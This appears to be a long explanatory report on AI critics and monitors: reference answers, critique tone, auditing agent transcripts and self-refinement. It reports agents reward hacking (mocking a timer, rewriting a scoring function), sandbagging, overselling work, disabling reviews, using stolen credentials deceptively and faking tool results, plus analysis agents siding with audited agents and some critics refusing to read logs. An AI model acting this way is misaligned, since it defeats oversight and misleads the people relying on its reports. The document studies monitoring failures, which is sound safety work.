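A critic given a reference answer can compare the model's answer with it instead of having to solve the problem. Krumdick and colleagues measured the effect on 1,200 answers that six models gave to 200 questions. Three analysts marked each answer, and the team dropped the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then served as judges. The table shows how closely four of them agreed with the analysts, measured by kappa.

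| Judge | No reference | The judge's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Human-written references helped most on questions that GPT-4o, the judge, had answered wrongly. On these, its kappa was 0.21 without a reference, 0.24 with its own answer as the reference and 0.67 with a human-written one. (A later revision of the paper gives 0.16, 0.13 and 0.81.) Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with the analysts better when it had good references than GPT-4o did when it relied on its own answers.

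With human-written references, the judges caught more wrong answers and rejected fewer correct ones. When the reference contained a mistake, they caught more wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones, since almost any answer will differ from a wrong key. A reference with a mistake could be worse than no reference, but a completely unrelated one did not have this effect.

Faulty references are easy to find. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of 40 reference answers in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, were wrong or inconsistent. For a question about the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), the reference written by GPT-4 gave 0 because of a sign error. The true area is 3, so a judge that trusted this reference would mark every correct answer wrong.

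The source of a reference mattered much less than its accuracy. GPT-4o's answers worked nearly as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed they were correct, so experts can check references instead of writing them. The study may somewhat exaggerate the benefit, because the analysts also saw the human-written references. A wrong reference could have misled the analysts and the judge in the same way.

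Reference answers help most when the same one can be used to grade many answers, as in an exam or a benchmark. Each email would need its own reference answer, which would be its correct label, and anyone who had that label would no longer need a critic.

A judge may also ignore the reference answer it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with false ones and measured whether 13 judges still graded by the reference. In one case, the reference answer to a question about the best goalkeeper became Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, so a judge following the reference should pass that answer.

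GPT-4o often failed this test. On science questions with randomly swapped references, its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than chance. Its accuracy fell less elsewhere, but always by at least 8 points. The judges most often erred by rejecting an answer that matched the reference, which is a false alarm when the reference defines what is correct. The losses nearly disappeared when the swapped reference agreed with the answer the judge would otherwise have given. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt did not solve the problem.

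Newer models did much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points. On the science questions, a version of Qwen3-30B trained to reason lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. The problem may be much smaller with current frontier critics, but two models are too few to be sure.

A critic is sometimes right to override the reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges identify a wrong reference and still grade the answer correctly, as a critic should in the triangle question. But overriding does harm when the reference is newer than the model's knowledge or reflects a local rule, such as the company's policy that a friendly email can be a complaint. The company could ask the critic to grade by the policy and report any conflict separately, so that a person can decide whether the policy or the model's knowledge is out of date.

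### The annotator's rationale

The rationale points the critic to the part of the work that the annotator relied on, which can expose a contradiction not visible in the final answer. In one of Chang and Geng's examples, Llama 3.3 70B added 20 and 25 to get 45, but then answered 50 because the user had suggested it. The auditor could detect without an answer key that the conclusion did not follow from the working, and Llama corrected itself.

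That method fails when the reasoning is wrong but consistent. Chang and Geng list 51 questions about causes that all five models still got wrong after the audit. In 8 of these, the model gave a verdict with no usable reasoning, so the auditor had nothing to inspect. In most of the others, the reasoning was coherent but relied on the wrong kind of evidence or missed a confounder.

A rationale can also cause false alarms. Dunivin and colleagues' rule depends on whether any reason the annotator cited is valid, but the annotator may have cited a bad reason for a correct label. Suppose an angry customer reports a broken kettle, and the annotator labels the email "complaint" because of its tone. The company's definition of a complaint does not include tone, so a critic that checks only the rationale would reject a correct label. The prompt should tell the critic to look for other support in the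 email before rejecting the label.

None of these studies ran the same critic with and without the rationale; the prompt comparison by Lin and colleagues comes closest. The company could answer this for its own task by running the critic both ways on emails with gold labels and comparing detection and false-alarm rates.

### The tone of the critique

When the critique goes back to the annotator for revision, its wording can change the result. Chang and Geng compared a polite auditor with an authoritative one, measuring how often the models abandoned correct answers and how often they fixed wrong ones. These rates affect the overall result in the same way as false alarms and detections, respectively.

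The authoritative tone worked better on school mathematics problems that each included a confident but wrong hint. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy was 95.4% before the critique, 94.4% after a polite one and 98.0% after an authoritative one. In one problem, Claude had correctly worked out that a house would cost $9,500 more than the buyer's budget. The polite auditor asked whether the hint of 11,403 meant a setup fee was missing, and Claude invented a fee to reach that number.

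The polite auditor had also repeated the wrong hint, so tone was not the only difference between it and the authoritative one. The published figures favour the authoritative tone, but they are hard to reconcile. The accuracy scores imply that authoritative critiques added about 124 correct answers across the six models, but the counts of changed answers show 46 fixed and 32 lost, a net gain of 14.

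On the questions about causes, Chang and Geng changed only the tone of the critique. This time the polite version did slightly better.

| Tone | Correct answers abandoned (of 518) | Wrong answers fixed (of 612) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 100 (19%) | 154 (25%) | +54 |
| Authoritative | 149 (29%) | 188 (31%) | +39 |

The authoritative tone made the models change more answers of both kinds. Chang and Geng suggest that this tone helps when a problem has a clear answer, but that on ambiguous questions a model takes it as evidence that its answer was wrong. This explanation fits the results, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to confirm it.

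Even the polite critique helped only because more than half of the original answers were wrong. At the same rates, in a set of 1,000 emails with 100 wrong labels, it would correct about 25 labels and make about 174 correct ones wrong.

### A different judge reverses the result

The gains in that table depend on GPT-4o's judgments of whether each answer was correct before and after the critique. Chang and Geng also had GPT-5.2 judge the same responses. The figures are wrong answers fixed minus correct answers abandoned.

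| Model that revised its answers | Net gain according to GPT-4o | Net gain according to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +42 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +30 | −11 |
| GPT-3.5 | +20 | −10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +11 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −42 |
| Total | +93 | −32 |

For three of the five models, the critique helped according to one judge and hurt according to the other. Chang and Geng conclude that the weaker judge had missed cases in which models gave up correct answers under pressure. GPT-5.2 may well be the better judge, but the comparison includes no human verdicts to confirm this. The disagreement also leaves the result on tone in doubt, because that result rests on GPT-4o's judgments alone. People could resolve this by re-marking a sample of the answers on which the two judges disagree, plus some on which they agree, in case both are wrong.

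## Auditing long agent transcripts

The email critic needs only a short email, a label, a brief rationale and a definition, and it sees them all at once. An agent's transcript records each command, its result and often the agent's reasoning, and can be millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens.

A critic auditing a long transcript has to pick out the few lines that matter. Auditors often split the transcript into pieces for the critic, but a piece can look harmless by itself if, for example, an agent alters a file early on and benefits from the change much later. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, point out that some failures are visible only when an auditor compares several transcripts, so a critic that reads one at a time will miss them.

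An agent also justifies its actions throughout a transcript, in its reasoning, code comments and messages to the user, whereas an email label comes with one short rationale. The critic often has little other evidence of why the agent did something. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

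A critic's verdict on a long transcript is also harder to check. A person can reread a short email in seconds, but confirming a critic's report that an agent never touched the tests could mean reading the whole transcript.

### The MALT transcripts

Measuring how well a critic audits agent transcripts requires transcripts that people have already judged. In October 2025, METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 tasks, mostly in software and research. It focuses on two kinds of misbehaviour.

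Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the task or its grader instead of doing the work as intended. One agent in MALT had to make a training script run faster while still training a model, but it submitted a link to the original, untrained model. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill from testers.

METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking by looking for odd scores, searching for keywords and running automated classifiers, and people then reviewed every one. A search for natural sandbagging found almost none, so METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or hold back. Claude's reasoning often mentioned these instructions, which would have given the answer away, so a second model edited the reasoning, changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". The sandbagging examples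 are therefore planted errors and have the same drawbacks as planted errors elsewhere.

Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 transcripts by hand and found 1,014 of them benign. METR presumed that the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts were benign, but estimated that 6% of those labels were wrong. It tested critics only on the reviewed transcripts. On the unreviewed ones, a perfect critic would have appeared to have a 6% false-alarm rate, because correctly flagging the mislabelled transcripts would have counted as false alarms.

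Each critic read a transcript in pieces, with the first five messages repeated in every piece as a reminder of the task, and gave a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. A lower cut-off score for flagging transcripts catches more misbehaviour but raises more false alarms. METR compared critics at a false-alarm rate of 5%, roughly what its staff could review during an evaluation. At that rate, the best critics caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Because there were only 103 examples of reward hacking, the true detection rate for it could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 92%.

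METR also hid the agent's reasoning from the critics. This clearly hurt their detection of sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking, where few transcripts had visible reasoning to hide. METR suspects that cheating leaves traces in the code, while sandbagging may leave none outside the agent's reasoning. If so, the 78% is probably optimistic for real sandbagging, because an agent that wanted to hide its ability might not write that down. METR also warns that its prompted examples are often obvious and that some sandbagging can't be detected from a transcript at all.

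Some of the missed cases were obvious. One agent, asked to make a program run faster, changed the clock so that the grader would measure only a thousandth of the elapsed time. The agent described this in a code comment as a "performance trick". OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements without "mocking timers", although the agent had mocked the timer.

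### The rerun with newer models

Hall and Thompson repeated METR's test in October 2026 with two of the original critics, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest critics caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Every critic caught a case in which OpenAI's o3 noticed that it shared a software library with the grader, then rewrote the scoring function to pass any submission.

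The critics were a year newer than METR's but detected sandbagging at about the same rate as METR's 78%. METR suspected that traces of sandbagging were missing from the transcripts, which would explain the similar rates, since even a better critic can't find evidence that isn't there. Disputable labels could also lower the detection rate, because METR counted any attempt at sandbagging as a positive and acknowledges that what counts as an attempt can be a matter of interpretation.

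Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to read the logs. Hall and Thompson thought a different prompt would probably have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the two studies would be comparable. An auditor has to count refusals separately from cleared transcripts, because the critic didn't judge the transcripts it refused to read.

### A 5% false-alarm rate when misbehaviour is rare

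In the email audit, a 15% false-alarm rate did more harm than good because correct labels outnumbered wrong ones nine to one. Misbehaviour in transcripts can be far rarer than wrong labels were in that audit. The next table shows the results of applying a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% to 100,000 transcripts.

| Share with misbehaviour | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Precision |
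|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

In the last row, reviewers would have to read about 63 flagged transcripts to find each real case. At an hour per transcript, one person would need about two and a half years to review all 5,075 flags, and 20 cases would still be undetected. Letting software act on the flags, for instance by voiding every flagged run, would not help, because by the break-even condition it improves accuracy only if more than 5.9% of the transcripts contain misbehaviour.

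Hall and Thompson conclude that the critics they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Such an estimate doesn't require knowing which flags are right. If both error rates are known, the share of misbehaving transcripts follows from the share that the critic flags:

share with misbehaviour = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

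When 1% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, the critic flags 5.75% of all transcripts, and the formula correctly estimates 1%. But if the false-alarm rate on the new transcripts is actually 6%, the critic flags 6.74%, and an auditor who still assumes 5% estimates that 2.3% contain misbehaviour, more than twice the true rate. The method works well for common behaviour, but rare behaviour requires a much more precise false-alarm rate than a test on 1,014 benign transcripts can give. The benign transcripts would also have to resemble the ones being audited.

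Changing the critic also changes the rates. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* describes a test on 2,904 coding transcripts in which Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give harsher severity scores than Claude Sonnet and Opus. A cut-off chosen for one model could therefore produce many more or many fewer alarms with another.

### A sceptical verifier for coding sessions

MALT can't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because METR went looking for bad cases and produced others itself. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from August 2026, tried to measure this in 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own work. The study looked for overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it leads the user to think its work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. It evades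 monitoring when it weakens a check on its work without the user's permission, for example by switching off a required review.

Claude Opus 5 labelled the transcripts using a long rubric for each behaviour. Claude Fable had drafted the rubrics from a description and some annotated transcripts, and the team then reviewed and rewrote the drafts. Opus 5 decided whether the behaviour was present, whether that was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if it was flagrant, as when an agent's reasoning showed that it knew a claim was false, or if it had serious consequences, such as deploying unreviewed code.

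The team ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, read cases the judge marked severe, and compared the results with a small set of transcripts they had labelled by hand. After several rounds, they added GPT-5.6 Sol as a sceptical verifier. For each severe case, it wrote the strongest argument that the behaviour was absent, weighed this against the judge's reasoning, and decided whether to overturn the label. People reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed and revised the rubrics again.

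Transluce did not report how many labels the verifier overturned, how often people sided with it, or how closely the judge matched the hand-labelled transcripts. The study therefore gives no detection or false-alarm rate for either model. The published results are shares of sessions:

| Sessions | Behaviour | Present | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| SWE-chat | Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% |
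| Transluce's own | Overselling | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Transluce's own | Monitor evasion | 0.7% | 0.0% |

These shares limit how high the judge's false-alarm rate could have been. The judge found severe monitor evasion in about 95 of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions. A critic with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged about 250 even if every agent had behaved perfectly, so the judge's rate for severe cases must have been below about 2%. But even a 1% rate would account for about half of the 95, so it makes sense to have a second model check the severe flags. The much more numerous non-severe cases had no such check.

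The verifier received only cases the judge had labelled severe, so it could remove false alarms but could not recover anything the judge had missed. The critic of the Apache emails had the same limitation, since it reviewed only positive labels. The rubric also required the judge to treat unknowns as not severe, and the team counted a case as severe only if they thought the transcript alone could prove it. The severe rates could therefore easily be too low.

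Omissions were especially hard to catch. For example, an agent might declare its code ready to merge without having started the reviews the project required. The larger judges could sometimes spot this, but only by checking the entire transcript for the missing reviews. The kettle rationale has a similar fault, but the email it omits is only a few lines long.

One SWE-chat user accounted for 41 of the severe monitor-evasion cases, almost half of the total, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. The 1.9% therefore can't be treated as the chance that a typical user's agent will evade a check.

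Agents often argue that a check doesn't apply to their change. Under the rubric for monitor evasion, the judge should not treat this argument as evidence. Only the system's instructions, the user's directions or files that already existed can establish that the check doesn't apply.

### When the critic takes the agent's side

In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes an unusually frank account of the AI agents that did much of the investigators' reading.

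The investigators gave the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, often with one agent managing layers of others, and estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Spot checks were difficult because an extract from a transcript made little sense without a lot of context. The investigators had to defer to the analysis agents on much of the work.

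Some errors went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent missed a large part of the data it was preparing for a chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain.

METR also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to side with the agent it was auditing and accept that agent's account without question. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private project and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

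The second review was further from the truth than the first, which can happen when the same model does both reviews and reads the same justification. METR saw no sign that either reviewer had lied, but this kind of leniency is harder to correct for than random mistakes because every summary is likely to err in the same direction. METR worries that its report may describe the agents' deception too charitably and exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

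METR couldn't exclude deliberate deception by the analysis agents either. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so part of the audit was self-critique, which raises the question of self-preference. The model had also knowingly joined other agents in forbidden activity, and the investigators worried that reading about this might make it more inclined to cover for them. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any.

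The transcripts were not fully trustworthy evidence, because about 7% contained some fake tool results. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but a critic that reads only the transcript might be unable to detect a careful forgery.

Better prompts reduced some of the problems, but METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors and written more useful, better calibrated reports. METR did not test this, since nobody did the same work by hand.

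The investigators defend their use of AI by saying that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time without it. The arithmetic supports this, since one person would need about 65 working years to read 1,300 transcripts at 100 hours each. People could have read a small sample well, but from that sample they would have struggled to trace messages between more than a thousand agents.

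The investigators could check some narrow questions directly, but not judgments such as whether an agent had meant to deceive. To find out whether their transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also tested a method for reconstructing event times against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. When they found that their classifier could not reliably tell apart two kinds of cheating, they merged the two categories in the chart.

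### Scoring an AI investigation against a human one

*How good are slop-vestigators?* measures how much AI investigators leave out. The study used a separate incident from the one in the METR report. It involved agents on a public wiki, and human researchers had already investigated it. Twelve models received the site's records, without the human conclusions, and had up to two hours to write a report of 2,500 to 3,000 words.

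Another model, Claude Fable 5.1, compared each report with 38 findings from the human report. Coverage of these findings made up 70% of the score, and the rest depended on how well the report's opening summary conveyed the story. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 51.5%, although it sometimes refused partway through and an older model took over. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR had used, scored 48.6% with two hours, 38.8% with thirty minutes and 29% with ten.

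GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4%, partly because it chose poorly what to include and left out some facts it had been able to find. When the researchers asked for a longer report, its coverage of the findings rose by 6 percentage points, the largest gain among the models tested this way. METR's analysis agents also often failed to highlight what mattered most.

The score measures overlap with one human investigation, so a true finding that the investigators missed would get no credit, and a score near 50% doesn't mean that half of a report was wrong. The check on the grader, Fable 5.1, was also limited. On one report, it came within 0.1 of the researchers' score for 26 of 30 findings, but the researchers had seen its scores first and changed them where they disagreed. The check on the opening summaries was stronger because the researchers scored 36 of them before seeing the grader's scores. The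 grader agreed with 91% of their clear preferences between pairs.

The researchers also tested whether models favor other models from the same company. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to trace the wiki agents to an AI company. However, the same was true when the researchers altered the records to point to Anthropic, and they found no statistically significant bias towards a model's own maker. The OpenAI models may need more evidence before naming a source. Whatever the reason, an auditor who relied on one of them could miss the origin of an incident.

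A critic can also rank transcripts usefully and still write a poor report about them. Anthropic tested its auditing process on three models designed to commit sabotage. The automated auditor exposed only one through its report or its overall measurements. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

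## What self-refinement does to label quality

The email critic has so far made a single pass over the labels. A self-refinement loop makes several, and the model that wrote the labels also criticises and revises them. For each email, the loop has four steps:

1. Label: the model reads the email and the definition of a complaint, then writes a label and a rationale.
2. Critique: the model rereads the email alongside the label and the rationale, and lists any faults.
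3. Revise: the model reads the critique and writes a label again, which can be the same as before.
4. Stop: the loop ends when a critique finds no fault or the rounds run out. Otherwise it returns to step 2 with the new label.

In the *Critic-CoT* refinement loop (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2025), the model revises its answer until its critique finds no error. After eight unsuccessful revisions, it goes back to its first answer and starts again, up to eight times.

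A cautious rule for accepting revisions can also leave almost every answer unchanged. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) describes a rule under which the model writes KEEP or CHANGE, and the software keeps the old answer by default. Under this rule, OLMo-3-7B answered 533 of 1,319 school mathematics problems correctly before revision and the same 533 afterwards. The software kept 1,301 of the original answers, 432 of them by default.

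### Where repeated rounds lead

The effect of a self-refinement round depends on g, the share of wrong labels it corrects, and h, the share of correct labels it makes wrong. If the software reverses every flagged label, as in the email audit, g is the detection rate and h is the false-alarm rate. In a longer task, g and h also depend on the reviser, which may fail to apply a good critique or apply it incorrectly.

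If a share a of the labels is correct before a round, then

accuracy after the round = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)g

Accuracy stops moving when the round spoils as many labels as it corrects, so that ah = (1 − a)g. Solving for a gives

final accuracy = g / (g + h)

Each round multiplies the distance from the final value, g / (g + h), by 1 − g − h. With g = 0.80 and h = 0.15, the final value is 0.80 / 0.95, or about 84.2%, and each round removes 95% of the remaining distance.

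| Round | Wrong labels corrected | Correct labels spoiled | Correct labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 900 |
| 1 | 80 | 135 | 845 |
| 2 | 124 | 127 | 842 |
| 3 | 126 | 126 | 842 |

Accuracy levels off by the third round, but the loop still changes about 250 labels each round. Which emails end up with the wrong label therefore depends on when the loop stops.

The formula doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. If the annotator had got only half the labels right, the same loop would have raised accuracy to 82.5% after one round and 84.1% after two. The loop improves labels only when the annotator's accuracy starts below the break-even point for a single pass. Above that point, the first round lowers accuracy, and more rounds at the same rates won't restore it.

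Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published this derivation in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They used two rates from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), where the "critique score" is g and the "confidence level" is 1 − h. They measured both rates in a single round and used them to predict the accuracy of eight models over five rounds. The measured curves followed the predictions closely. When they varied the starting accuracy, accuracy still converged on the same final value. However, each round of their loop just asked the question again, without a critique step.

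If h is zero, accuracy climbs towards 100%. The email labels would go from 900 correct to 980 and then 996. But the company would need the gold labels to protect every correct label.

Zhang measured g and h for 29 open models on three benchmarks. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, GSM8K of school mathematics problems, and Corr2Cause of questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. The last column below gives the formula's result for Zhang's counts, assuming the rates stay the same.

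| Model and benchmark | Accuracy at the start | g | h | After one round | Final accuracy at constant rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 87.6% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 43.0% | 64.6% |

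The first row is close to the email example. Llama-3.1-70B corrected more than a third of its errors and spoiled only one correct answer in 18, but it lost accuracy because it started with many more correct answers than errors. Olmo-3.1-32B corrected a smaller share of its errors and still gained accuracy, because it rarely changed a correct answer.

In the last row, the loop made nearly a fifth of the correct answers wrong but still raised the score by 25.5 points. Part of this gain may come from a poor first prompt that almost any second attempt would have improved on, because the first score of 17.4% is very low for school mathematics.

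### Why the rates change between rounds

The formula assumes that a label's history doesn't matter. *MarkovScale* (2026), which models repeated revision in the same way, explicitly assumes that whether the next answer is correct depends only on whether the current one is, and calls this a deliberate simplification.

In practice, the rates in the second round depend on what happened in the first. A label that is still wrong after one round is probably on an email that is hard for the model to classify, and a label that the model has just made wrong is on an email that it misclassifies. Suppose the second round corrects half of the 20 errors that survived the first round and a fifth of the 135 new ones. It then corrects 37 of 155 wrong labels, so g falls from 80% to 24%. The rate h should fall too, because the labels that stayed correct mostly match the model's own classifications.

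In the extreme case, the model has a fixed reading of every email and gives the same label regardless of the one it is shown. The first round would still correct 80 labels and spoil 135, but the second would change nothing. Accuracy would stay at 84.5% instead of settling at 84.2%. The accuracy curve is almost the same as with constant rates, so a good fit to it is weak evidence that the rates are constant. Counting the labels that change in the second round would easily distinguish the two cases, since about 250 would change with constant rates and none with fixed readings.

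Yang, Zhang and colleagues report that the rates held steady in their tests. Other experiments suggest that most of the effect comes early. In *KOR-Bench* (2024), a set of reasoning puzzles, models had up to five rounds of correction, and most of the improvement came in the first two. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), each pass after the first revision added almost no information, even when the passes came from different models.

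The kind of error also affects how soon a loop stops producing corrections. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), DeepSeek's correction rate levelled off at 20% after the first round, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving and reached 68% and 61% by the third. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper proposes that a model can often fix a slip by rechecking its work, but has to rethink a problem from the start if it set it up wrongly. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that critics miss more of the errors made by strong annotators.

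Some errors survive every round of self-refinement, just as a critic misses some errors no matter how many times it runs. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) calls these errors blind and models how their number changes. The number falls if corrections to other errors carry over to the blind ones, and it can grow if the model learns from its own uncorrected output.

### The early dispute

In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan and colleagues introduced a loop in which a model writes feedback on its own output and then revises it. They reported that this could improve the output with no extra training. Later that year, Huang and colleagues tested the idea on reasoning problems and reported a negative result in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

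In one test, GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school mathematics problems. After one round of self-correction without outside feedback, it had 183 right. In a second procedure, the experimenters used the answer key to have GPT-4 revise only its wrong answers, and the score rose to 195.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, used these totals to work out how many answers GPT-4 could have corrected and spoiled. In the second procedure, no right answer could become wrong, so GPT-4 must have corrected exactly four of its nine errors. In the first, it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers, but it could have corrected any number of the nine errors. GPT-4 could therefore have been quite good at fixing mistakes and still lost accuracy. With 191 right answers and nine wrong ones, spoiling about 2% of the right answers would cancel four corrections.

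Two papers from 2024 helped explain the conflicting results. Tyen and colleagues showed that models struggled to find reasoning errors but could often fix them when told where they were. Zhang credits them with identifying error detection as the bottleneck. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues distinguished the various settings that researchers had been calling self-correction. The distinction matters because Huang and colleagues found that self-correction made the same model's results worse in one setting and better in another.

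*Reflection or Re-Generation?* repeated the comparison with five newer models. Telling each model whether its answers were right, without giving the correct ones, raised accuracy over unaided revision by 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and by up to 7.4 points for GPT-4o. Part of the gain presumably came from models leaving an answer alone when told it was right. The models did not always fix the errors they were told about, and the share they corrected varied widely.

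### Self-critique, cross-critique and reasoning models

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores a critique by the answer it leads to, because a critique can reach the correct verdict and still be bad. When people reviewed critiques from an earlier benchmark, they rated 26% of them as low in quality even though the verdict was right.

The test has 2,093 questions from eight benchmarks in mathematics and science. Each of six models answered the questions and criticised and corrected its own answers. It then criticised and corrected other models' answers, half of which were wrong.

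| Model | Its own first answers | After self-critique | Other models' answers (50% right), after cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6% | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | 65.6% |

Self-critique lowered the accuracy of all five conventional models. Only o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length, improved. Tang and colleagues see this as a clear difference between the two kinds of model.

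The separation is less clear in the individual benchmark results. All of o1-mini's net gain comes from College Math and ARC, a set of school science questions. On the other six benchmarks, self-critique lowered its score by an average of 2.9 points. Its first answers on College Math and ARC were strangely poor. It first scored 68.1% on ARC, where every other model scored at least 86%, although it had the best first score on olympiad problems. Something other than reasoning, such as the format of its answers, may have gone wrong in the first pass.

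The conventional models lost the most accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA and MMLU-STEM. GPT-4o fell by 10.0 and 17.4 points on these, and by an average of 1.5 points elsewhere. Tang and colleagues attribute these losses to the specialised subject matter. That may not be the whole explanation. Qwen2.5-72B-Math fell from 86.3% to 50.7% on MMLU-STEM, even though it had just answered most of the questions correctly and so presumably knew the subject.

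In cross-critique, every model raised the accuracy of the other models' answers above the initial 50%, but four of the six would have scored higher by solving the problems themselves. GPT-4o, for example, scored 58.6% alone and 55.1% when correcting other models' solutions. Tang and colleagues made the test deliberately hard by choosing wrong answers from the strongest models available and correct answers from the weakest.

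Additional rounds of self-refinement helped little. The benefit shrank steadily as the rounds continued for Llama, Mistral Large and the mathematical Qwen model, while o1-mini maintained it best.

Reitich found that which model helps the other can matter more than whether the two models differ. Each model solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again while able to see the other's worked solutions.

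| Model that solved again | Solution it saw | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral's | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 83.8% → 67.4% |
| Mistral | Llama 3.2's | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 34.6% → 85.2% |

The stronger model lost accuracy by reading the weaker one's work. Neither model wrote a critique here, so the result doesn't contradict the finding by Jin and colleagues that a weak critic can help a strong model. But it shows the risk of giving a strong model a weak model's full answer. It also shows that g and h depend on the particular combination of models, prompts and tasks, so a company can't look up their values for a model and expect them to apply to its emails.

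Lu and colleagues suggest that later reasoning models already check their work before giving a first answer, which would leave fewer errors for a separate refinement loop to fix. In Zhang's tests, some reasoning models still gained several points from revision, but Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 mathematics answers and made 31 correct ones wrong. That run is hard to interpret because a length limit cut off about half of the model's first attempts.

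Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B to correct itself, using critiques that had either led to a correct answer or confirmed one. The training raised its first-attempt score from 89.6% to 91.7% on GSM8K and from 50.4% to 57.6% on a set of 500 competition problems. Having the trained model critique and revise its answers added another 1.6 points on GSM8K, but only 0.2 points, or one problem, on the competition set.

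The same model did better on the competition problems, scoring 64.6%, when it wrote 96 separate answers to each problem and took the most common one. Using the critic to discard suspect answers before the vote raised the score to 66.6%. Filtering leaves other answers to choose from when the critic rejects one, whereas a refinement loop keeps only its latest answer.

### Five rounds on real labels

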